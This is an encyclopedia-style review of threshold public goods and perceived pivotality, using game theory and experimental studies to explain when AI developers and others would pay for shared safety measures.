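# Perceived pivotality and willingness to pay for AI safety

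## Threshold public goods and safety spending

A threshold public good is a benefit open to all that is provided only if total contributions reach a minimum level. A bridge is an example, because people can't cross it if it is only half built. A contributor is pivotal if the good would be provided with their contribution but not without it, and perceived pivotality is the probability they assign to being pivotal. Since the early 1980s, researchers have run small-group experiments to learn when people pay for such goods. The same question arises in AI safety, the attempt to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence, because much of the protection that one company or government pays for also benefits those who paid nothing.

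Willingness to pay is the most money, computing power, revenue or time an actor would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Safety investment is anything an actor actually gives up to lower AI risk. This includes delay as well as research budgets, so a company that holds back a finished model for two months to test it has made a safety investment even if the testing itself cost little.

### Public goods and free riding

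Economists define a public good by two properties. It is nonexcludable, which Cowen explains in *Public Goods* as meaning that it is prohibitively expensive to keep nonpayers from enjoying it, and it is nonrivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. In Cowen's example, each neighbour values a fireworks show at ten dollars and can watch it from a window. Few will pay the organiser ten dollars, because each hopes to watch at the others' expense. This free riding can leave the show unfunded even though the neighbours together value it at more than it costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that the definition has little to do with whether a state or a private firm supplies the good.

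*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) was an early attempt to treat AI development as a collective action problem between companies. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest account in these terms in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that markets may supply too little safety because a company pays for its safety measures itself but cannot capture all the benefit. In their account, the public goods are mainly the knowledge that safety research produces and the protection that comes from using it. Computing power, research money and specialists are rivalrous and excludable, so they are not public goods.

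### An example with five developers

Suppose that five AI developers could set up a shared safeguard, such as a system for spotting dangerous misuse across all their products. Each can pay 10 or nothing, and the safeguard works only if at least three pay. If it works, it is worth 30 to each of the five, including those who did not pay. Otherwise, those who paid lose their money.

The table gives one developer's net gain, depending on how many of the other four pay. The two right-hand columns show a different safeguard without a threshold, where every payment of 10 adds 6 to each developer's benefit.

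| Others paying | Threshold: pay | Threshold: don't pay | No threshold: pay | No threshold: don't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 24 |

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. With the threshold, it is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to pay. A developer that pays alone spends 10 and is worse off, because the safeguard is still two payments short.

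It is also an equilibrium for exactly three developers to pay. Each payer nets 20 and would get 0 if it withdrew, because the safeguard would then fail. The other two developers get 30 each, and either would drop to 20 by paying. The same holds for all ten possible trios. A fourth payment adds no benefit and lowers the five developers' combined gain from 120 to 110, so any of the four payers would be 10 better off if it stopped. Two payments are also unstable, since either payer could save 10 by stopping and any of the other three developers could raise its payoff from 0 to 20 by paying.

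Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games of this form and found that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of players to pay, whether or not players get their money back when the good fails. Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, studied a related game in which players hold unequal amounts and the reward grows with the total. They proved that a self-interested player contributes only if the contribution turns failure into success, but even a pivotal player may not contribute. In one of their cases, a project needs 10 and cannot succeed without a player who holds 9. That player would get back only 7.5 even if everyone joined, and so keeps the 9. This problem does not arise for the five developers, because each values the safeguard at three times the amount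 of a payment.

If the safeguard has no threshold, each payment of 10 creates 30 of benefit across the group and returns 6 to the payer, so not paying leaves a person 4 better off in every row of the table. The only equilibrium is that nobody pays, although each of the five would net 20 if everyone paid. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* treats such cases as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

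The threshold turns a game with one inefficient equilibrium into a coordination game with additional equilibria that leave every player better off (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009, *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*). Each developer is still tempted to free ride, since it would rather be one of the two that get 30 without paying. But a developer that expects exactly two others to pay now has a selfish reason to pay as well. That expectation is hard to form when developers cannot see each other's choices, so they have to go by the probability that they are pivotal.

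People often fail to hit the required number of payers exactly. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports the closest experimental match to the example. Small groups received a good only if a set number of members each made a fixed payment. Among groups that could not talk, 35 per cent fell short and slightly over half of the successful groups had more payers than they needed, so fewer than a third hit the number exactly. Groups that could talk chose exactly as many payers as the good required, and they got it every time. For the developers, this would mean agreeing in advance on which of the ten trios will pay.

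Rauchdobler and colleagues found that imposing a threshold on a public good that did not need one left groups worse off, unless participants got a full refund when their group fell short. They put 102 participants into groups of three and gave each person 20 points. Every point in the common pot paid half a point to each member, provided that the pot reached a threshold of 21, 39 or 57 points. A comparison condition had no threshold. Participants could give any amount, could not communicate, and decided once for each condition. They gave more when the threshold was higher, but often not enough to reach it, because they overestimated what the others would give. Strangers with a single try face about the hardest version of this problem, and AI developers can at least talk to each other. Still, a group can know about the better equilibria in the table and fail to reach them.

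### Summation, weakest-link and best-shot goods

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three kinds of public good by how contributions determine their level. The level of an ordinary summation good depends on the total of all contributions, that of a weakest-link good on the smallest contribution, and that of a best-shot good on the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city's defences. If safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best builder.

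At one extreme, the safeguard in the five-developer example needs all five payments. It is then a weakest-link good with two equilibria, everyone paying and nobody paying, and free riding is impossible because a developer who refuses to pay goes without the safeguard too. At the other extreme, one payment is enough. Nobody paying is then no longer an equilibrium, since a lone payer nets 20, but each developer would rather wait for another to pay.

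Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods than for summation goods and worse for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, later found that pattern among participants who moved one after another. The theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions. In Varian's model, best-shot and summation goods have the same outcome, in which one party makes the entire contribution. His weakest-link result is also worse when the parties differ, because the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) deals with intermediate cases: "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still help, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest counts most but others still matter.

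### Four kinds of AI safety investment

Blomquist and colleagues applied the scheme to AI. Their example of aggregate effort is shared standards for safety assessment, their weakest-link example is basic precautions and monitoring in every country, and their best-shot example is breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). Actual safety investments fit these types less neatly than the examples do.

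Published safety research is a best-shot good when one result settles the matter and anyone can then use it. Much research instead accumulates through tests, replications and partial findings, which makes it closer to a summation good. Whoever funds the research gains a reputation and sometimes a better product. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability work and methods for overseeing advanced systems among the research that may also raise capabilities, so a laboratory may fund such work for ordinary commercial reasons. Because of this overlap, a company or state may also keep a safety advance to itself to avoid helping a rival.

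Precautions on a developer's own models include testing, security and safeguards against misuse. Deliberate misuse fits the weakest-link description, because an attacker can pick the least protected system. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one company's strong security measures protect little if competitors deploy vulnerable systems. But if accidents with a faulty product mainly harm the people who use it, each developer's precautions remove its share of the total harm, whatever other developers do. Precautions also benefit the developer paying for them more than any other kind of safety investment does, by attracting customers who want a dependable product, improving the developer's reputation and reducing its exposure to lawsuits.

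The hardest case to classify is a joint slowdown, or pacing, in which developers slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. If a single developer that races ahead can endanger everyone, the slowdown is a weakest-link good. If only the few leaders need to slow down, it is a threshold good like the one in the example. If every month of delay by any developer gives safety work some extra time, it is a summation good. Which of these holds depends on how far behind the other developers are, and that changes. A slowdown also arguably belongs in none of these classes. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, gives "mutual restraint" its own chapter, apart from those on best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases where people contribute resources from cases where they hold back from doing harm. A slowdown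 brings the developer the least private benefit of the four, since the developer gives up revenue and its place in the market. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found broad agreement that competition undermines precautions. The papers it covers differ mainly on whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

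Emergency response, the capacity to contain an AI incident once it has begun, looks like a best-shot good if one capable team can find a remedy that works for everyone. But someone has to detect the incident first, and Blomquist and colleagues' comparison with disease surveillance suggests that detection is a weakest-link good, because an incident can start wherever nobody is watching. The remedy may also fail if some operators never apply it. A good response team limits a developer's own losses and liability in a crisis, but is mostly an expense in years without one.

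Misclassifying a measure wastes effort. Blomquist and colleagues note that it makes little sense to negotiate an international agreement on a measure that organisations can carry out effectively on their own, or to press individual firms for something that requires coordination.

### Value to society and value to the payer

In the five-developer example, the safeguard is worth 30 to each developer and 150 to the five together. It might be worth thousands more to the public, but the table omits that value, and it would not influence a developer that counts only its own gains. Estimates of what society should pay for AI safety therefore do not predict what a particular company will pay.

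Varian formalizes the gap between the effort a self-interested party will make and the effort that is best for society. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a system works, given total effort *x*, let *v* be what success is worth to one party, and let *c* be the cost of a unit of effort. A self-interested party adds effort until *v* × *P*′(*x*) = *c*, where *P*′(*x*) is the increase in probability from a little more effort. Society does best when effort continues until the sum of everyone's *v*, multiplied by *P*′(*x*), equals *c*. Suppose another unit of effort costs 1 and raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and success is worth 30 to each of five developers. The unit is then worth 0.3 to the developer that pays for it and 1.5 to the group, so no single developer will buy it even though the group's benefit exceeds the cost.

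Liability can close the gap by making a party pay for harm to others that it could have prevented. Varian shows that for a summation good, it is enough to charge the party with the lowest cost of effort for everyone else's losses when the system fails. This rule does not work for a weakest-link good if the other parties receive the money as compensation, because they stop making an effort once their losses are covered, and the system depends on every party's effort. That case requires a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell below a set standard of care.

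Grey and Segerie illustrate such pressures with the drug industry, where companies compete hard but rarely race to the bottom on safety because they face regulators who can refuse approval, large damages, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. In 2025 they judged these pressures weak in AI, where liability law was underdeveloped and customers struggled to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. How much that weakness matters depends on what *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) calls the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. In its model, developers that face little or no trade-off between safety and performance keep safety high even against rivals of similar ability. Those that do face a trade-off, and do not bear the full risk themselves, may cut safety to get ahead. In August 2026 *The 2026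 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, at least, developers lacked a private reason to use methods they already had. The report called for stronger incentives and accountability.

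## How the belief that one's contribution is decisive affects giving

People deciding whether to pay towards a threshold public good seldom know whether their contribution will decide if the threshold is met, so they have to weigh a sure cost against a chance of being pivotal.

### The decision rule

Let *q* be perceived pivotality, *v* what the good is worth to the person, *c* the cost of paying, and *w* any pleasure in giving, which economists call warm glow. Paying is the better choice if

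*q* × *v* + *w* > *c*

Gee and Schreck (2016), in *Do Beliefs About Peers Matter for Donation Matching?*, derive a rule of this form by comparing the expected value of paying with that of keeping the money. The chance that the good is provided without the person's help counts equally on both sides, so it cancels out. Bolle (2017) notes in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection* that Anthony Downs described the same condition in words in 1957 for citizens deciding whether to vote. In the example of the five developers, paying costs 10 and the safeguard is worth 30 to each, so a developer that takes no pleasure in giving should pay if it thinks its chance of being pivotal is above one third.

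That chance depends on what the others do. Suppose the good needs *k* payments from a group of *n*, and each of the others pays independently with probability *p*. A person is pivotal if exactly *k* − 1 of the *n* − 1 others pay. The binomial formula gives the probability:

*q* = C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to pick *k* − 1 people out of *n* − 1. For five developers and a threshold of three, it is 6, because the other four developers can form six different pairs. The formula then becomes *q* = 6*p*²(1 − *p*)². The table shows the results for one developer.

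| Chance that each other developer pays | Safeguard fails either way | Payment is decisive | Safeguard works either way | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5% | under 1% | −8.5 |
| 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% | −2.1 |
| 50% | 31% | 37.5% | 31% | 1.25 |
| 70% | 8% | 26% | 65% | −2.1 |
| 90% | under 1% | 5% | 95% | −8.5 |

Perceived pivotality is equally low in the top and bottom rows, because a developer thinks its 10 will be wasted if it expects almost nobody else to pay, and unnecessary if it expects almost everybody else to. Even in the middle row, the chance of being pivotal is only 37.5 per cent, so paying is barely worthwhile. If the safeguard were worth less than about 27 to each developer, a selfish developer would not pay at any value of *p*.

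Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, use the formula to find equilibria in which every player decides partly at random whether to pay. Each player must then be indifferent between paying and not paying, which for the developers means 6*p*²(1 − *p*)² = 1/3. The solutions are about 0.38 and 0.62. If each developer pays with probability 0.62, the safeguard works 72 per cent of the time and each developer nets about 15 on average. At 0.38, it works 28 per cent of the time and each nets about 5. The five would do better to agree on which three will pay, which would net them an average of 24 each.

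The lower solution is also a tipping point. If developers expect one another to contribute at a rate slightly below 38 per cent, paying stops being worthwhile and contributions collapse. If they expect a slightly higher rate, all of them want to pay until the expected rate passes 62 per cent, when free riding becomes attractive again. The same five companies, with the same costs and benefits, can therefore settle at very different levels of safety investment.

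The formula assumes that the other four developers decide independently. If they tend to make the same choice, it is rare for exactly two of them to pay, so the chance of being pivotal in the middle of the table is lower than the formula gives.

Bolle and Spiller's version of the rule also allows for altruism. A developer that counted the safeguard's full value to the group, 150, would need only a one-in-fifteen chance of being pivotal. It would pay whenever it thought each of the others had between a 12 and an 88 per cent chance of paying. If it also got a warm glow worth 10 or more from paying, it would pay whatever it expected the others to do.

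### Criticality, self-efficacy and expected impact

Psychologists who study these games often write about criticality, sometimes as a synonym for pivotality, but Bolle and Spiller distinguish the two. In experiments where people choose one after another, a player is critical if the group can no longer reach the threshold without that player. Suppose two of the five developers have publicly refused to pay. Each of the remaining three is critical, but each is pivotal only if both of the others pay. When a good needs everyone's payment, every player is critical from the start but may still be almost certain that paying is pointless.

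Self-efficacy is a vaguer notion, the belief that one's own effort can help bring about a result. A company might be sure that it could build its part of a safeguard but also sure that its rivals would let the project fail. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, cite Norbert Kerr's finding that people feel less effective in larger groups.

Expected impact is the chance of making a difference multiplied by the size of the difference for everyone affected. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a loss of 100,000 has the same expected impact as a certain benefit of 100, though perceived pivotality is much lower in the first case. Philosophers disagree about how to think of such cases. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, starts with an easy one, in which a factory owner's poisonous waste kills a girl downstream and one person's act plainly made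 the difference. Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, considers harder ones, such as consumer purchases, where enough people choosing differently would prevent serious harm but no single choice seems to matter. She asks what people ought to do in those situations, whereas the decision rule predicts what they will do.

Giving in a threshold game is not in itself evidence for the decision rule, because people also give when there is no threshold. Ledyard (1994), in *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research*, describes a standard game in which four people each receive five dollars and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. No one is ever pivotal in this game, yet groups typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their money. Every dollar given costs the giver 50 cents on balance and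 is certain to bring the other three \$1.50 between them. People may give because they care about that impact, or they may have other motives. To support the decision rule, an experiment has to show that people give more when they think they are more likely to be decisive.

### Naming the contributors

van de Kragt and colleagues offered criticality as the explanation for the success of the groups in their experiment that could talk. Those groups had named what the experimenters called a minimal contributing set, just enough payers to secure the good. Each named person then knew that the good depended on them, and knew that the other named people knew the same about themselves. The experimenters also found that naming a set reduced the risk people felt they were taking and their conflict over what they ought to do.

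The arithmetic supports this explanation. Without an agreement, a developer in the example that thinks the others are all equally likely to pay has at most a 37.5 per cent chance, by its own estimate, of being pivotal. Once the five developers agree on which three will pay, each of the three is pivotal if the other two keep their word. It should pay if it thinks each of them is at least 58 per cent likely to do so, because 0.58 × 0.58 is about one third, the chance at which paying breaks even. If it is 90 per cent confident in each, its estimated chance of being pivotal rises to 81 per cent and its expected benefit to about 24, against a cost of 10.

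But besides identifying the contributors, people who talk make promises they may feel bound by, and they may start to care more about the group. Comparing groups that talked with groups that did not cannot separate those effects from the effect of believing that one's contribution is decisive.

### Choosing in turn

When people choose in turn, they can learn more about whether their payment is needed, even without talking to each other. Erev and Rapoport (1990), in *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, ran such a game using the example's groups of five and threshold of three. Suppose all five players are selfish and know that the others are too. The first two can refuse because they expect the last three to pay. Each of the last three then finds it worthwhile to pay, because the group can't reach the threshold unless all three do.

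In the first experiment, groups whose members chose in turn and saw all earlier choices did significantly better than groups whose members chose privately and at the same time. In the second, more informative experiment, some players learned only about earlier refusals and others only about earlier contributions. The groups that heard about refusals did significantly better. The decision rule predicts this result because each refusal leaves fewer people who can still provide the contributions needed, while each contribution makes it more likely that others will provide the rest. If people mainly copied one another, news of refusals should have discouraged them from contributing.

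Bolle and Spiller report that Chen, Au and Komorita (1996) also found that critical players contribute more often when people choose in turn. In *A Probabilistic Model of Criticality in a Sequential Public Good Dilemma* (1998), Au, Chen and Komorita credited Amnon Rapoport with showing in 1987 that criticality was an important influence on contributions. They replaced the all-or-nothing predictions that Erev and Rapoport had tested with a model in which criticality is a matter of probability, and the model fitted their data. Their model is more realistic for a case like the five developers, where one has paid, one has refused and the third must choose. By strict reasoning, the third could also refuse, because the last two can still complete the set. But if the third doubts that both of them will pay, its own payment has some chance of being decisive.

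Winton Au (2004) studied this in a game where players did not know how many people were in their group. Hillenbrand and Winter report that contributions fell, and that some people held back because they feared the group was too small to reach the threshold. Hillenbrand and Winter saw only suggestive evidence in Au's study that the uncertainty reduced contributions by lowering perceived criticality.

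### Learning from earlier rounds

In Bolle and Spiller's experiment, people reacted to having been pivotal. They put 160 participants into groups of four and varied the number of contributors needed from one to four, keeping each threshold for eight rounds and reshuffling the groups every round. Half the participants played an ordinary threshold public good game in which contributing cost 40 per cent of the benefit, so a selfish player should contribute if the chance of being pivotal is above 40 per cent.

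About 36 per cent of players contributed when one contribution was enough to provide the good, and more than three quarters did when all four were needed. If the choices were independent, the contribution rates imply that a player's actual chance of being pivotal was 26 per cent at a threshold of one, 36 per cent at two, 44 per cent at three and 47 per cent at four. All four figures are fairly close to the 40 per cent at which contributing breaks even. At the two lower thresholds, people contributed more than selfish players would have, while at the two higher ones many held back even though contributing would have raised their expected earnings. In the model that best fitted the later rounds, the warm glow of contributing was worth about a quarter of its cost.

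For half of the participants, having been pivotal in the previous round multiplied the odds of contributing by about 2.4. The other half played a mirror-image game, in which contributors received money but reaching the threshold imposed a larger loss on everyone. There, having been pivotal cut the odds of contributing by more than 60 per cent, as expected if people respond to how much their choice matters. Bolle and Spiller infer that players expected to be pivotal again even though they faced new partners. That expectation had some basis, because each session had only eight people and one round gave some indication of how cooperative they were.

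From four versions of the game, Bolle estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of players belong to a type that always contributes, whatever the odds. He calls them "putative pivots" because they may overestimate their own importance, although he allows that they may simply be very altruistic, which would lead to the same choices.

### Evidence against the rule

Hillenbrand and Winter obtained the opposite result when they asked people directly about their beliefs. Their 438 participants played a single round of a volunteer's dilemma, a threshold game in which one volunteer is enough for everyone in the group to receive 10 euros. Volunteering cost 4 or 5 euros. Participants chose a probability of volunteering by filling a virtual urn with blue balls. They then estimated their chance of being pivotal by stating how often, in 100 identical situations, nobody else in their group would volunteer.

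On average, people overestimated the chance that their volunteering would be decisive. Those who gave higher estimates should have been more willing to volunteer, but their chosen probability of volunteering was about 2.4 points lower for every 10 points added to the estimate. The cost of volunteering had no detectable effect. People who expected others to volunteer were more willing to volunteer themselves. This pattern, known as conditional cooperation, is strange in this game because a second volunteer adds nothing.

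The order of the questions may partly explain this. Participants reported their beliefs after choosing, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Someone who had just volunteered might assume that other people were much the same, and so give a low estimate of the chance that they were the only volunteer. In the games where people chose in turn, whether a player was critical depended on the other players' moves and not on the player's own character, so those experiments are better evidence about cause and effect. But they show that people respond to information about being needed, and Hillenbrand and Winter's result is a reason not to assume that those who say they are needed will be the ones who pay.

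### Gee and Schreck's fundraising experiment

Gee and Schreck tested the rule outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2012, they and an American educational charity sent fundraising letters to 2,567 people who had attended one of its programmes in high school. The letters differed in a single paragraph. The control letter made an ordinary appeal. A second version included an offer to match donations dollar for dollar, up to \$3,000 for a group of 600 alumni. In the other three, recipients read that they belonged to an anonymous group of ten from their own year, and that a donor would add \$50 if at least one, two or three of the ten gave any amount, depending on the version.

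The \$50 went to the charity, so people who received the offer gained nothing personally by securing it. In the decision rule, *v* is the value they put on the charity receiving it. Gee and Schreck repeated the offer in a laboratory with 100 students in ten sessions of ten. Each student had \$16 and chose whether to give \$5 to an educational charity, once with no bonus and once for each of five thresholds. The last column of the table is calculated from the laboratory giving rates, on the assumption that people chose independently.

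| Offer | Gave in the field | Gave in the laboratory | Actual chance of being pivotal in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1.6% | 24% | – |
| Dollar-for-dollar match | 2.3% | – | – |
| \$50 if 1 in 10 gives | 2.0% | 39% | 1% |
| \$50 if 2 in 10 give | 2.3% | – | – |
| \$50 if 3 in 10 give | 3.7% | 50% | 7% |
| \$50 if 5 in 10 give | – | 43% | 26% |
| \$50 if 7 in 10 give | – | 45% | 12% |
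| \$50 if all 10 give | – | 42% | under 0.1% |

In both the field and the laboratory, giving was highest at a threshold of three and at least twice as high as with no bonus. But the field result rests on few donations. Eleven of the 299 people who received the threshold-of-three letter gave, compared with 17 of the 1,071 who received the control letter. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in the simplest analysis, but only at the 10 per cent level once Gee and Schreck allowed for similarities among people from the same year. They could not show that the threshold of three did better than the thresholds of one or two, or than the ordinary match. In the laboratory, a threshold of three did significantly better than a threshold of one, but not significantly better than the higher thresholds.

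If pivotality explains the field result, recipients must have misjudged their chance of being pivotal. The highest giving rate that occurred was 3.7 per cent. If each of a recipient's nine classmates gives at that rate, the chance that none of them gives is about 71 per cent, and the chance that exactly two give is about 4 per cent. A donor was therefore far more likely to be pivotal at a threshold of one than at a threshold of three, yet the threshold of one drew the fewest donations of any bonus offer. No group with a threshold of two or three earned the bonus. Recipients who expected the same of their classmates at thresholds of one and three would have seen a better chance of being pivotal at three only if they thought each classmate at least 14 per cent likely to give, nearly four times the highest actual rate.

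Such mistakes are plausible, since the alumni had no way of knowing how rarely their classmates gave. But Gee and Schreck could not observe what the alumni believed, which was one of their reasons for running the laboratory experiment.

### What the measured beliefs explain

After the students had chosen whether to donate, Gee and Schreck asked them how likely it was that each possible number of the others, from zero to nine, had given at each threshold, and paid them more for accurate answers. They then compared each student's choices across thresholds, controlling for the general effect of each threshold. Students were 2.2 percentage points more likely to give when their perceived pivotality was 10 points higher. Among the 57 students who gave at some thresholds but not others, the increase was 4.3 points. McBride had earlier found a similar association in threshold public good games.

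Beliefs about being pivotal help to explain why a given student donates at one threshold and not at another, but the association is modest and does not explain why giving peaked at a threshold of three. Giving was 11 points higher there than at a threshold of one, and the gap was still 10.7 points when Gee and Schreck took perceived pivotality into account. Those two figures imply that students thought they were only about one percentage point more likely to be pivotal at a threshold of three than at a threshold of one. The same calculation implies that average perceived pivotality was highest when all ten had to give, even though giving was not highest there.

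Another of their analyses, which included the students' belief about how likely the others were to reach the threshold by themselves, supports the same conclusion. Under the decision rule, that belief should not affect giving, since a donation adds nothing to the bonus if the others reach the threshold anyway. Yet a 10-point rise in it went with a 6.6-point rise in giving, compared with 4.8 points for the same rise in perceived pivotality. The students avoided giving when they thought the bonus was out of reach, but not when they thought it was safe. Gee and Schreck suggest that some people may want to be on the winning side. Conditional cooperation like that observed by Hillenbrand and Winter would produce the same pattern.

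Another reason for caution is that the students' beliefs were not randomly assigned, so those inclined to give may simply have expected more giving from others. When Gee and Schreck used only each student's first decision, the association with perceived pivotality was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Also, 42 per cent of students gave when the bonus required all ten to give, although the actual chance that the other nine would all do so was less than one in a thousand.

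### Thresholds as goals and social cues

A stated threshold may also affect people in ways unrelated to their odds of being decisive. "At least three people" is a goal, which can motivate people who never consider whether they are decisive. The threshold also hints at what others are likely to do. A request for three donors in ten implies that three in ten is a reasonable number to expect, whereas a request for one in ten suggests that giving is unusual.

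Weber, Kopelman and Messick (2004) argue in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* that people often do not calculate consequences and instead ask themselves what someone like them does in a situation like this. They expect calculation to predict behaviour best when the setting is impersonal and the financial stakes are obvious. A letter about one's old classmates is personal and not mainly about money. Hillenbrand and Winter likewise found that people volunteered more when they thought volunteering was the appropriate thing to do.

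Gee and Schreck considered six rival explanations for their results, including that a match signals a good charity and that it makes giving cheaper, and found that none of them predicted the success of the threshold of three. The six did not include goals or social norms, and either could have played a part, because all three threshold letters mentioned a group of ten people from the recipient's own year and the control letter did not. Thinking about classmates could therefore explain some of the difference between 3.7 and 1.6 per cent. Comparing the three threshold letters with one another avoids this problem, but with so few donors, the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance.

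The effect of a threshold on the amount people give is just as ambiguous. In *Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution*, twelve groups of five received a reward if their total contributions reached a threshold, and the amount they gave depended on that threshold. A higher threshold changes the chance that one person's contribution is decisive, but it also raises each person's equal share of the cost, which people may aim for because it seems fair.

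Being pivotal can also affect how others judge a person. Bolle and Spiller cite an experiment by Bartling and colleagues in which people assigned more responsibility for an outcome to voters whose votes had been pivotal. Someone who expects to be decisive may therefore pay to avoid blame. Perceived pivotality would still cause giving in that case, but through concern for reputation, without any calculation of benefits.

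Erev and Rapoport's second experiment comes closest to a clean test, which would keep the threshold and the wording the same and change only what people know about the others. The threshold was three throughout, and people cooperated more when they heard that others had refused. This is the best evidence here that being needed matters in its own right.

### What the rule predicts for an organisation

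To apply the rule to a company, *w* has to stand for the private benefits of paying, which the company gets whether or not the joint effort succeeds. The value *v* is what success is worth to the company, plus however much its leaders value the benefits to everyone else. If the private benefits cover the cost, the company should pay whatever its rivals do and whether or not it believes its contribution is pivotal. If they don't, the rule predicts that the company will invest most when the outcome is in doubt and least when its managers think the industry is certain to succeed or certain to fail.

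When the stakes are very high, paying can be worthwhile even if the contribution is unlikely to be decisive. A company that expected to lose 1,000 times its payment if a safeguard failed should pay if its chance of being decisive is even slightly better than one in a thousand. A company that refuses must think the chance is lower, expect to bear only a small part of the harm, or think the safeguard would make little difference.

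The rule also predicts that the same announcement can encourage some companies to pay and discourage others. Suppose one of the five developers publicly commits to paying. If another developer thinks each of the remaining three has a 30 per cent chance of paying, its estimate of its own chance of being pivotal rises from 26 to 44 per cent, which is enough to make it pay. If it thinks each has a 70 per cent chance, its estimate falls from 26 to 19 per cent, and it has even less reason to contribute. Publicising commitments should therefore help most where companies doubt that enough others will pay, and it may reduce contributions where companies already expect others to pay.

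Members of an organisation can hold different beliefs about its chance of being pivotal, so its decision can depend on how they combine those beliefs. In *Elicitation Mode Effects on Group Decision-Making*, groups acted as single players in a sequential threshold game and decided by something close to a simple majority. Suppose two of a developer's five directors put its chance of being pivotal at 60 per cent and the other three put it at 20 per cent. The average, 36 per cent, is just enough to justify paying 10 for a safeguard worth 30, but a majority would vote against it.

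## Motives that do not depend on making a difference, and excuses that do

In the decision rule *q* × *v* + *w* > *c*, only the first term depends on being pivotal. If *w*, the value of the act of paying, is usually large, people will keep paying even when they know their contribution isn't needed, and persuading them that it is decisive will have little effect on whether they pay. The rule also applies to someone who turns down money to avoid causing harm. They are giving up the money for a better outcome, and may accept it once others seem certain to cause the harm anyway.

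### Warm glow and the expressive motive

The expressive motive is the desire to act on one's values by paying, whether or not the payment changes the outcome. It is broader than warm glow, the pleasure of giving. A person who refuses to own tobacco shares may get no pleasure from refusing and simply not want to profit from smoking. Philosophers call such reasoning deontological when it follows a rule about how to act, whereas consequentialist reasoning looks only at results. Some finance researchers call the expressive motive "value alignment", a term unrelated to AI alignment.

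Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary donation whether the donor wants to help the charity or to express support for it, because the donation does both. They can separate the two motives by changing what a payment achieves while keeping its meaning the same. *The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that earns \$1 a share, has committed 40 cents of that to charity and pays out the rest. A selfish investor would pay up to 60 cents for the share, and so would an investor who cares only about what the charity receives, since it gets its 40 cents whoever owns the share. An investor with an expressive motive would pay more, to own part of a generous company. If the donation goes ahead only when the investor buys, the investor who cares about what the charity receives should also pay more than 60 cents.

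### An auction of charitable stocks

Bonnefon and colleagues turned this example into an online experiment. Each participant started with \$2 and chose a charity, which had \$1 set aside for it. The participant then bid for one share in each of three companies. A neutral company paid its whole profit to the shareholder. An ethical company passed 10 to 50 cents of its profit to the charity, and an unethical one took 10 to 50 cents from the charity and added it to the shareholder's dividend. After each bid the computer drew a random price between zero and \$2, and the participant bought the share at that price if the bid was higher. Participants did best to bid exactly what a share was worth to them, because the bid determined whether they bought it but not the price they paid.

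Participants first took a quiz on where the money would go after a successful or a failed bid. They had three attempts to get a perfect score; 832 of 1,047 did, and the others left the experiment. Without the quiz, someone who wrongly thought a higher bid sent more money to charity could have looked like someone with an expressive motive.

In the non-pivotal condition, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. In the pivotal condition, it did so only if the participant bought. Let *s* be the dividend and *t* the transfer to charity. Suppose a participant values each dollar the charity receives at *a* when owning the share and at *b* when not owning it. The best bids are then:

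Non-pivotal: *s* + (*a* − *b*) × *t*

Pivotal: *s* + *a* × *t*

A pure consequentialist cares equally about the charity's money in both cases, so *a* equals *b* and the non-pivotal bid is just the dividend. *b* is zero for a purely expressive bidder, so the two bids are the same.

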